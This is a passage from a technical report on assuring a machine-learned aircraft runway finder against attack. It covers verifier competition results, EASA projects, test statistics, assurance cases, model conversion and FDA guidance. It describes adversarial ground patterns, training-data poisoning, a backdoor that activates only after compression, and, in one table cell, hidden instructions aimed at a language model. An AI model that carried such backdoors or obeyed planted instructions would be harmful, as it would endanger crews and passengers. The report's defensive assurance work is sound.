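| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 proved, 17 disproved |
| Aircraft taxiing controller, joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 60 | 59 proved, 1 disproved |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | None proved, 36 disproved, 9 unanswered |
| VGG-16, a classifier of photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 proved |

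Size isn't the only obstacle. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, yet the best tool proved every property in its set, which allowed changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. The road-sign classifiers are much smaller than VGG-16, but nobody proved any property of them. Their weights are mostly restricted to plus or minus 1, and the questions allowed each colour value to change by up to 15 steps. The people who proposed each set also chose its questions and time limits, and for some other image classifiers in the competition they deliberately left out the easy questions. The table therefore shows how the tools did on particular questions, not how they would do on a typical network.

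The taxiing controller is the most interesting case for a runway finder. A camera image has too many values for anyone to describe the set of all images that show a taxiway. A second network in front of the controller therefore generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A verifier then has to cover four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. However, the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and that network was presumably never trained to generate an attacker's pattern.

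Even a perfect proof about ACAS Xu provides only limited assurance of security. It covers every reported position in the region, including false ones. But if an attacker fakes the position of a nonexistent aircraft, the network will give the correct advice for avoiding it, and the drone will turn unnecessarily.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round their results, which can matter when an answer is close to the limit. The second-placed tool had no wrong answers, but its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI system wrote much of the program. An authority would want to know who had checked such a tool. A good solution would be for the verifier to produce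 a proof that a much smaller program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

### What EASA's projects achieved

In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They concluded that the methods can help to assess whether a model is stable, robust and behaves as intended, and so help to meet several of the objectives in EASA's guidance. The competition table includes a similar Collins estimator, one of the networks on which the best tools answered every question.

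MLEAP, a later two-year project for EASA, was a harder trial. Airbus Protect carried it out with the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, which sells verification software. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) covers air traffic control speech, ACAS Xu and the inspection of aircraft for dents. It found that, except for models with few inputs, most of the robustness properties engineers can currently verify are local, meaning they hold near a particular input.

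The inspection network has more than 21 million weights, which makes it much closer than ACAS Xu to the size a runway finder might need. The team took 48 photographs and checked whether the network's findings would hold if any or all of the pixels around each suspected dent became one step brighter or darker. For an area 50 pixels square, that allows 3²⁵⁰⁰ different images, a number with 1,193 digits, so no test programme could try them all. Numalis's tool covered them in about half an hour per analysis and showed that the findings were stable.

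One step is a tiny change, though. When the team allowed larger changes, the calculated ranges became too wide to give a meaningful result. The team had also replaced one of the mathematical functions in the designers' preferred network with a simpler one to make the analysis practical, and this changed how well the network found one type of dent.

A stable answer can also be wrong. On the unaltered images, the network classified only 61 of 105 marked areas correctly, and its wrong answers were stable too. A runway finder that always placed the runway 20 metres to the left of its true position could pass the same analysis.

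In tests on 522 images, the original network did badly under simulated blur, noise and extra brightness, which can affect any camera without an attack. A manufacturer whose network fails such tests has no reason to pay for an adversarial test yet.

When the team formally analysed a heartbeat classifier elsewhere in the project, they unexpectedly found that several of the recordings with unstable answers had wrong labels. The same check might flag runway images whose labels an attacker had altered, although the team didn't test it on deliberate tampering.

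EASA said in its guidance that it would use MLEAP's results to complete its proposed means of compliance. According to EASA (2024), the final report also supports the agency's AI rulemaking and its work on the industry standard. The consortium recommends combining formal analysis close to important inputs with statistical tests across a wider range. That is sensible for safety, but the statistical tests are much weaker against an attacker.

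### Why 30,000 safe landings aren't enough

The formula used for the 21 failed decal tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the probability of completing *n* independent landing approaches without a failure, where *p* is the failure rate per approach. For large *n*, this probability falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 30,000 independent approaches without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10⁻⁴.

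| Failure rate to rule out | Approaches needed, all without failure | Time at one approach every ten minutes, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5.7 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 570 years |

A simulator would be much quicker, as long as its pictures are realistic enough. The tests also have to be independent, which is easy to overlook with images. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a runway detector from the company Xwing whose final test set had 3,488 real images from only nine flights. Pictures from the same landing look alike. If the nine flights counted as nine tests, a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above 28 per cent. (Durand and colleagues used a simulator for their own estimate of the failure rate.)

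Even 30,000 independent tests say nothing about an attacker, and a definition by a NASA researcher shows why. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, 1(x) is 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is how often that input occurs. The model determines the first part and the world determines the second. Testing estimates the sum by drawing inputs as the world does.

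Suppose the runway finder fails only on a millionth of the pictures it would normally meet. There is a 97 per cent chance that 30,000 tests would include none of them. But an attacker chooses the picture. If he can find one of these pictures and put it in front of the camera, then Pr(x) is 1 for that landing approach, and so is the probability of failure. As Pai notes, a model with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so the attack will keep working. Durand and colleagues recommend including rare cases in the tests and weighting them by how likely they are in operation. This is right for fog or low sun, but it would give an attacker's picture almost no weight.

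An authority could try to sample attackers instead. If 30 expert teams all failed to fool the network, the authority could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 10 per cent of such teams would succeed. That would give little assurance, because one success is enough and the successful team can publish its method. The authority also couldn't sample the attackers of 2045.

This is why security standards grade how rigorously developers build and check a protection and how hard it would be to defeat, rather than requiring a rate. Pai points out that the guidelines for ordinary aviation software also deliberately avoid failure probabilities, but he expects authorities to require numerical targets for learned components. Safety engineers may therefore soon have a failure rate for the runway finder, but they would be wrong to reuse it in the security case.

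Attack testing fits a graded scheme reasonably well if the testers report their effort. For example, they might report that four specialists with the weights and a copy of the camera spent six weeks trying and couldn't move the runway's reported position by more than 5 metres with any pattern up to 10 metres square. That describes the skill, access and time that an attack would need to exceed, which are already factors in the effectiveness score. Like any such rating, the result should carry a date.

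### Making the problem smaller

People who want model-specific evidence can reply that most discouraging results come from general-purpose models, while an aircraft needs a small model for one task. Durand and colleagues show how narrowing the task can help. Their runway detector had to meet DAL C and fail in no more than one approach in 10,000. In a worked example that varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, an early estimate put the failure rate at 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit. Most of the failures came at long range, so the designers could meet the target by switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

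The model is also trained on every runway the aircraft is expected to use. This makes sense for an airline with a known list of airports, although machine-learning contests don't allow training on the test cases. Knowing the runways in advance also helps security, because testers can photograph each one, measure where an attacker could place a pattern, and test the model with patterns in those places.

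The restriction to 2 miles is less useful against attackers than against accidents. It removes distant views, where a pattern on the ground would cover few pixels, and keeps close ones, where it would cover the most. Narrower operating conditions make accidents rarer by excluding difficult inputs, but they make attacks harder only if they also exclude inputs that an attacker can produce.

The more definite benefit of smaller models is that they are easier to verify formally. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers couldn't handle realistic aerospace models. The 2026 results suggest that this is now too pessimistic for some networks, particularly if the designer chooses an architecture that is easier to verify. In Daedalean's design, conventional software already does part of the work, and moving more of it out of the network would leave a smaller network to verify. The designer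 would still have to check that the smaller network works in rain and low sun.

The limit at DAL C helps in a different way, because it leaves the rest of the aircraft to prevent the worst outcomes. If a monitor already keeps a false runway within a small offset of the real one, the evidence about the model has to show only that attacks are difficult. Current methods can support that claim. They can also show that one design is easier to fool than another, or that a supposedly harmless change has made a network worse. They can't yet show that a camera-based network will resist every pattern an attacker could put beside a runway.

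### Results that would change minds

An open contest would be a fair test for both sides. A manufacturer could publish the weights of a well-defended runway-detection model, along with the camera's details and a simulator, and pay anyone who designed a pattern that shifted the model's estimate of the runway's position by more than an agreed distance. The organisers would then print or paint the best entries and fly past them.

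If nobody won in two or three years, people who prefer containment would have to accept that attack testing can support a claim about at least one kind of model. A certificate might persuade them sooner, but only if it covered any pattern small enough to fit beside the runway, the network still worked well in ordinary weather, and a separate program checked the proof. A certificate that covered only changes of one brightness step shouldn't persuade them.

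People who want model-specific evidence should change their minds if small teams kept breaking the models within weeks, especially if they broke each repaired version as quickly as the last. The case for such evidence would also be weaker if the only networks that resisted attack were too inaccurate to help a crew. Its supporters could still ask for controls on the training data, since these don't depend on measuring resistance. But they would have little reason to make approval depend on a robustness score, and the manufacturer would probably do more good by spending the money on a second sensor that works on a different principle.

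## What evidence each architecture needs: one system worked three ways

No single measurement can show that the runway finder resists attack, so an authority has to judge many weaker pieces of evidence together, such as signatures, test reports, wiring diagrams and contracts. An *assurance case* sets out how they are meant to combine. The Goal Structuring Notation standard, quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), defines one as a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined use in a defined environment.

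### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Suppose the manufacturer's *claim* is that the runway finder will load only weights that the developer released. The *evidence* might be a report that testers gave the box 500 altered files and it rejected them all. The *argument* is that 500 rejections support a claim about every possible file because the box checks a digital signature, which nobody can forge without the developer's key. The *assumption* is that the key is still secret. If someone steals it, the test report will remain accurate but will no longer support the claim.

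Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes three ways to justify a system: by claims about its behaviour, by compliance with standards, and by analysis of its vulnerabilities. It notes that a case can combine these approaches, especially when the system contains both off-the-shelf and purpose-built parts. Aircraft manufacturers rely mainly on compliance, and *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues) reports that the term "safety case" was not common in avionics when it was written. An assurance case for the runway finder would therefore probably supplement the usual compliance documents.

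American regulators have been moving towards explicit arguments. The FAA supports a framework called the Overarching Properties, in which an applicant argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied the framework to a learned system that recognises which lights are plugged into an aircraft's computers. They found it useful mainly because it exposed several *defeaters*, meaning doubts that would undermine an argument if true. Finding such doubts is a good reason to write an assurance case even if no authority requires one. The main danger is that a fluent argument can make thin evidence look adequate, so someone should be assigned to look for defeaters.

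### What security adds to a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues started from the outline of an ordinary safety case for a device such as an infusion pump and asked what would change if someone might attack it. The outline contains two claims, that the device is safe now and that it will stay safe. The first claim depends on how staff are trained, how they configure the device, and whether the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluated.

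They found that a significant part of the case had to address security explicitly. The description of the environment had to include attackers and their resources. The claim about the future had to cover malicious events and the gradual weakening of protections as attackers improve. This weakening might shorten the equipment's working life. The claim about equivalence could keep its wording, but it became much more important. They also included threats to the evidence itself, because someone could tamper with a testing tool so that it doesn't report what it finds.

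That last addition matters a lot for learned models because almost all the evidence about them comes from software tools and data sets. The altered labelling tool that marks every runway slightly to the left is one such threat.

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) calls a safety case without security "incomplete and unconvincing" in *Security-informed safety*. A working group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) found little guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security case, so it offers a framework for one in *Security Informed Safety* (2025).

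The most developed method for assuring the machine-learned part is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a reusable argument with blanks for the developer to fill in. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a full worked example for a car's emergency braking system.

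AMLAS starts with a safety requirement for the whole system and translates it into requirements that a model can be tested against. In one example, the requirement that a car should identify pedestrians in their correct position becomes a requirement that no box the model draws may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. For the runway finder, a limit on the sideways error shown to the crew would become a limit, in pixels, on the error in the runway's corners. The top claim is that the model meets its requirements in a defined environment. AMLAS states the assumption that those requirements are correct and leaves its justification to the wider safety case.

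AMLAS addresses security mostly at the deployment stage, where it lists adversarial behaviour alongside sensor noise as a cause of erroneous inputs. Data poisoning happens earlier, before the model is trained. The method requires training data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, but a set of images could pass checks on all four qualities and still contain a planted trigger. A developer who wants to use AMLAS for security therefore has to add a claim about where the data came from and who could change them.

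### The top claim and its seven parts

A suitable top claim for the runway finder would be:

> The runway finder stays acceptably safe throughout its service life, on the runways and in the conditions it is approved for, against the attackers described in its security assessment.

The words "described in its security assessment" limit the claim, so an authority should read that description first. If the description leaves out people who can paint the ground, the case can miss an obvious attack even if the rest of it is sound.

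The table divides the top claim into seven sub-claims. The first two columns of evidence concern the runway finder. The remote column concerns the advisory service for drone pilots, because runway detection is poorly suited to remote hosting. That column assumes the drone operator buys the service from another company. Each cell gives the evidence, then who can produce it (in italics), then what it can't show. "No accepted method" marks cells where no published standard or official guidance provides a test that would settle the sub-claim. These marks are judgements, and no authority has issued such a list.

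| Sub-claim | Isolated runway finder | Networked runway finder | Remote drone advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data and weights are authentic** | Signed record of where each image, label and starting weight came from and who changed it. *Developer.* Can't show that a downloaded image or weight was sound to begin with. | The same record, extended to camera frames that aircraft send back for retraining. *Developer and airline.* Can't show that nobody staged the scene in a frame. | **No accepted method** if the provider withholds its training records. Audit of the provider's data controls. *Independent auditor.* Can't show which data trained the version in use. |
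| **The loaded model is the one verified** | Tests of the signature check, and a comparison of the box's answers with the trained model's. *Equipment maker.* Can't show that the answers agree on other pictures. | The same, plus a nightly check of the weights on each aircraft. *Equipment maker and airline.* Can't expose a false file that someone has also added to the approved list. | Attestation report from each server. *Provider, with the operator checking it.* Can't show that the weights in memory haven't changed since start-up. |
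| **Manipulated inputs are resisted or detected** | **No accepted method.** Report on attacks with patterns and lights, stating the testers' skill, access and time. *Independent testers.* Can't rule out patterns that nobody tried. | **No accepted method.** The same report, plus tests with false GPS and terrain data. *Independent testers and aircraft manufacturer.* Can't rule out untried combinations. | **No accepted method.** Tests with false weather, traffic and map data, and with hidden instructions if a language model reads them. *Operator, if the provider allows it.* Can't show how the next version will respond. |
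| **Interfaces admit only authorised data** | Inspection for hidden radios and live ports, and attack tests on the file loader. *Equipment maker.* Can't control what the lens sees. | Gateway rules, the list of permitted senders, and attempts to get round both. *Aircraft manufacturer.* Can't show that a permitted sender is sending the truth. | Tests of the login system, with a separate key for each drone. *Provider and operator.* Can't show what the provider's own administrators might do. |
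| **Loss or falsehood of the output is survivable** | Simulator trials in which crews face missing and false runway symbols. *Aircraft manufacturer.* Can't show that every tired crew will react as the volunteers did. | The same trials with the monitor running, and an analysis of what the monitor and network share. *Aircraft manufacturer.* Can't find a shared supplier that nobody recorded. | Flights in which testers cut off or falsify the advice. *Operator.* Can't cover kinds of failure that nobody rehearsed. |
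| **Changes are re-assessed** | Report for each new file or part, listing the evidence it affects. *Equipment maker.* Can't cover changes outside the aircraft, such as new runway markings, unless someone reports them. | The same report, covering the connected systems. *Aircraft manufacturer and anyone who modifies the aircraft.* Can't cover a gateway change that its maker doesn't announce. | Notice of each new version, and nightly test results. *Provider and operator.* Can't reveal a change that the test questions don't touch. |
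| **Attacks and vulnerabilities are found and handled in service** | Crew reports, and camera frames collected at maintenance. *Airline and equipment maker.* Can't give a warning before the next collection. | Logs from the gateway and monitor, and a plan for issuing fixes. *Airline and aircraft manufacturer.* Often can't separate an attack from a fault. | Incident records and agreed reporting deadlines. *Provider and operator.* Can't include incidents that the provider missed or kept to itself. |

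The sub-claims depend on one another. A false answer does harm only if an attacker causes it and the monitor and crew then fail to catch it, so strong evidence that a false answer is survivable can compensate for weak evidence that the system resists manipulated inputs. The manufacturer will have to rely on this, because there is no accepted method for showing resistance in any of the arrangements. But survivability also depends on the interfaces. If one intruder can reach both the runway finder and its monitor, trials with a working monitor show little about what would happen in an attack.

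The three architectures differ more in who produces the evidence than in what evidence they need. The maker of the isolated runway finder can produce most of the evidence alone. For the networked version, the aircraft manufacturer and airline must also contribute, and the gateway's maker may need to as well. For the drone advisory, much of the evidence is held by a provider that doesn't need the approval and may have little reason to help.

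#### One cell opened up

Each cell of the table represents a lot of work. Netkachova and colleagues built a case for an avionics gateway that controls traffic between groups of applications with different security levels, which is roughly what the networked runway finder would need. They began with the requirement that all communication between the groups follow one security policy, then refined this into a more detailed claim that all such traffic goes through the gateway.

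To support that claim, they listed ten more about the actual software. The configuration file must contain no channel that lets applications bypass the gateway, the operating system must enforce that file correctly, and nobody may alter the programs after they are built. The system's parts must also be set up correctly before any data passes through. Each claim might be the responsibility of a different person, such as the engineer who writes the configuration file or the supplier of the operating system. The team acknowledged that it would need a more formal model to show that the ten claims form a complete set, and left that for later work.

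They also found that one fixed policy was unlikely to suit every situation. Under a high security threat, the gateway might cut off the most safety-critical applications from everything else. But in a difficult flight, the crew might need a message from outside that the normal policy would block. Safety and security engineers have to settle such conflicts together before the aircraft flies. For the runway finder, they would need to decide whether the gateway should keep passing GPS data to the monitor when it detects signs that an intruder is altering the data.

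The ordinary software around a model can be easier to attack than the model itself. In an example from the University of York's guidance, a vehicle's sensors correctly detect an obstacle, but an attacker could still make the vehicle hit it by falsifying the data sent to the part that sets its speed.

### Showing that the box computes what the developer trained

A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but the file on the aircraft is rarely the one that came out of training. Developers train the model on large computers, using software unsuitable for an aircraft, then convert it into code for a small processor with different arithmetic. The evidence from training applies to the aircraft only if the conversion preserved the model's behaviour.

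*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA (2025), describes three versions of a model: the one in the training software, a written description that defines what the model computes, and the one on the target processor. The description links the other two and contains the operations and weights, but nothing that matters only during training.

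A description can have one of four defined levels of exactness. The lowest gives only the mathematics, and the next adds the number format. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can't go above 127, so a description at that level has to state what happens when the model adds 1 to 127.

The third level fixes the order of every operation, because computers round after each step and the order can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the format has too few digits to store −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. A neural network adds thousands of products, so two correct programs that add them in different orders can give slightly different answers. The highest level also specifies how the processor carries out each step, so that the two versions agree to the last bit.

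Exact agreement is costly, and most systems don't need it. The alternative is an error budget. If *f* is the true answer, *g* the trained model's answer and *h* the answer from the box, then

|*h* − *f*| ≤ |*h* − *g*| + |*g* − *f*|

Suppose the runway finder's sideways error must stay below 4 metres and the trained model's largest error in testing was 3.2 metres. The box's answers must then be less than 0.8 metres from the trained model's. Valot and colleagues work out similar budgets for other measures of accuracy, and the strictest budget sets the limit.

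They tested the method on two models for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight, and the strictest limit allowed a version's output to differ from the trained model's by 0.008 in the model's own units. On 4,288 test samples, the 32-bit version on an embedded processor never differed by more than 0.0000007. They tried the less precise formats on an ordinary server. Versions with 16-bit and 14-bit integers passed, and versions with 12-bit and 10-bit integers failed. Of the two 16-bit floating-point formats, one passed and one failed.

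The limit of 0.008 may be too generous. Its formula in effect assumes that the conversion errors are unrelated to the errors the model already makes. If every conversion error made an existing error worse, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.003, which is roughly the largest difference that the passing floating-point format produced. The 32-bit result is safe under either limit, but a manufacturer that wants to use a compressed model should make the stricter calculation, especially if the result will support a security argument.

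The second model, which estimates loads on the helicopter, gave similar results, with the 32-bit versions far inside their limit. Neither is a vision model. Valot and colleagues also derive a budget for models that draw boxes around objects, which is closer to what a runway finder does, but they did not test the budget on such a model.

The conversion also involved more manual work than the diagrams show. The team had to adjust the exported descriptions to suit the programs that generate the embedded code. Those programs couldn't handle one of the operations in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that model by hand in another tool. Each step could introduce a mistake or let someone alter the model between the last test and the signature.

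The main security weakness is that the team measured the differences on test samples and didn't prove a limit for all inputs. The team acknowledges this and also doubts whether EASA's objective, which confines this check to the test set, is sufficient. Hua Ma and colleagues hid a backdoor that appeared only after compression. With such a backdoor, the original and compressed models could agree closely on every ordinary picture and pass the comparison, but disagree completely on a picture with the trigger.

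A proof that covered all inputs would expose that backdoor, because it would show that a large difference is possible. The proof wouldn't expose a backdoor that was already active in the trained model, because a perfect conversion would preserve it. The claim about training data therefore needs its own evidence.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, takes the more direct approach of repeating the verification tests on the final hardware after compression. This catches a loss of accuracy without an error budget, but it requires the correct answer for every test picture. The comparison needs only the trained model's answers, so developers can run it on millions of unlabelled pictures. The two methods complement each other, and the runway finder should have both.

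With a remote service, the customer can't make this comparison without a copy of the trained model. The provider may also run the same weights on several types of processor, and the answers may vary slightly with how many customers' requests a server handles together. Small differences hardly affect a distance, but they could change "route suitable" to "route unsuitable" when the model's output is close to the threshold between them.

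### What a change reopens

Paterson and colleagues say that the deployment stage applies to every update as well as to the first release. BSI (2025), the British standards body, likewise treats upgrades and maintenance as occasions to assess the earlier assurance case. Redoing everything after each change would waste money, but checking only the part that changed is dangerous. An assurance case helps because it records which evidence depends on which assumptions.

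| Sub-claim | Retrained model | New network connection | Move from on-board to remote hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and weights authentic | Redo for the new data and labels | Keep | Keep if the weights are the same |
| Loaded model is the one verified | Redo | Keep, unless files can now arrive over the connection | Redo for the new processors and software |
| Manipulated inputs | Redo | Keep the camera tests and add tests for the new inputs | Redo for images altered or compressed on the way |
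| Interfaces | Keep | Redo | Redo |
| Loss or falsehood survivable | Check the monitor's limits and the crew trials | Redo if the monitor can be reached the same way | Redo with delays and outages |
| Changes and attacks in service | Update the records and reference tests | Add the new companies to the plan | Rewrite around the provider |

**A retrained model** can make the monitor's limit unsuitable even though the box and its wiring stay the same, because the limit was chosen for the old model. In the earlier example, the difference between the network's position and the GPS position had a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a limit of 15 metres caused about 6 false alarms in 10 million comparisons. Suppose the new model works better in rain but is slightly less precise, so that the standard deviation rises to 4 metres. The same limit would then cause about 2 false alarms in 10,000 comparisons,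 roughly 300 times as many. Crews might stop trusting the system, or an engineer might widen the limit, which would let attackers introduce larger position errors without triggering an alarm.

Evidence from attack tests doesn't transfer reliably either. A pattern that failed against the old weights might work against the new ones, so the testers should at least repeat their best attempts and design some new patterns for the new model. They should also compare the old and new models on the same pictures to see where the answers changed most. If the largest changes are all at one airport, the cause might be tampering or better training data from that airport.

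**A new network connection** doesn't change the model, but it invalidates the assumption that the system is isolated. The original assurance case should therefore explain what that assumption covers. It could record that data enter only through the lens and the maintenance port, that the estimated difficulty of altering the weights depends on this, and that anyone who adds a data link must revisit the estimate. The companies also have to agree which of them updates the case, and that company needs access to the original.

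**A move to remote hosting** preserves the least existing evidence. The records of the training data still apply, as do the results of tests on the model's ordinary accuracy, provided that the images reach the server unaltered and the new processors give equivalent answers. The developer has to gather nearly all the other evidence again. AMLAS warns that getting data over external networks may slow a model unacceptably, and discovering this after dismantling the on-board version would be expensive. If a drone company moved its route advisory from the pilot's computer to a cloud service, it would be sensible to run both for a few months and compare their answers before relying on the new one.

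Some changes come from outside the product. Paterson and colleagues describe a learned system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in hospitals revealed dangerous conditions that the designers had not identified, so the team had to revisit the original hazard analysis even though nobody had changed the model. A newly published attack should also prompt a review of the security case, as should the sale of used runway finders to a buyer the manufacturer doesn't know.

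### What American regulators ask of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires more specific documents for connected devices than the aviation authorities do, and some of them would fit into the table above. Since March 2023, federal law has required the maker of a "cyber device" to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes for keeping the device secure and supplying updates, and list the device's software components. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that an attacker might exploit.

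The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly. Its cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025 and reissued in February 2026 to match new quality-system rules, includes devices with hardware, such as a USB or serial port, that someone could use to make a connection. By that standard, the isolated runway finder would be a cyber device because of its maintenance port.

Separate FDA guidance documents deal with machine learning. A draft from January 2025 covers the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices and lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats. Guidance finalised in December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can get advance approval for later changes to a model.

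| FDA document | Main contents | What the equivalent would add for the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and security risk assessment | Risks across the whole system, including update servers and suppliers | A written description of the attackers in the top claim |
| Software bill of materials | Commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, and how long their makers will support them | A warning that support for the library that runs the network will end before the aircraft retires |
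| Architecture views | Diagrams of the system, including how one attack could harm many patients and how updates reach the device | A diagram of how one stolen key could reach the whole fleet |
| Security test reports | Results, with the testers' independence, methods, scope and time spent | A record of effort for attack tests on the network |
| Description of data and model performance | Where the data came from, how the maker kept training and test data apart, and how well the model works | Evidence on origin, though not proof against poisoning |
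| Plan for managing vulnerabilities | How the maker will find, disclose and fix weaknesses | Deadlines and named contacts for fixes |
| Predetermined change control plan | Planned changes, how the maker will test them, and their expected effects | A faster route for routine retraining |

Aviation rules already cover some of this evidence. For example, the threat model and test reports correspond to work under ED-203A. The architecture views are useful because they make the applicant diagram an attack that affects many patients at once. An ordinary safety assessment of one aircraft can easily miss that kind of harm.

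The FDA's documents also leave the marked cells of the evidence table empty. In its draft on AI, the FDA tells makers to consider evasion and poisoning but sets no level of resistance that a model must reach. A software bill of materials identifies the program that runs a neural network but does not by itself describe the images used to train it. FDA reviewers have to use their judgement, as EASA's would.

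The change control plan is the most interesting item for an aircraft. In it, the maker describes each planned change, the tests it must pass and its effect on safety, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original application. A later change that stays within the plan needs no new submission. The runway finder's maker might plan to add training images from new airports each year without altering the network's structure. The plan could require the new model to stay within the old error limits at every airport already covered, keep false alarms from the monitor below a stated rate, and pass the comparison between the trained and embedded versions.

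Such a plan suits accidental errors better than attacks. An attacker who knows that the manufacturer will retrain every January, and which tests the new model must pass, knows when to poison the data and what the poisoned model must get right. The plan for a runway finder should therefore include a check on who supplied and labelled the new images, and tests that the people handling those images never see. It should also stop the automatic route if the check or the tests find anything odd. A fix for a newly discovered attack will often fall outside the plan because nobody could describe it in advance, so the manufacturer would still need an emergency procedure agreed with the authority.
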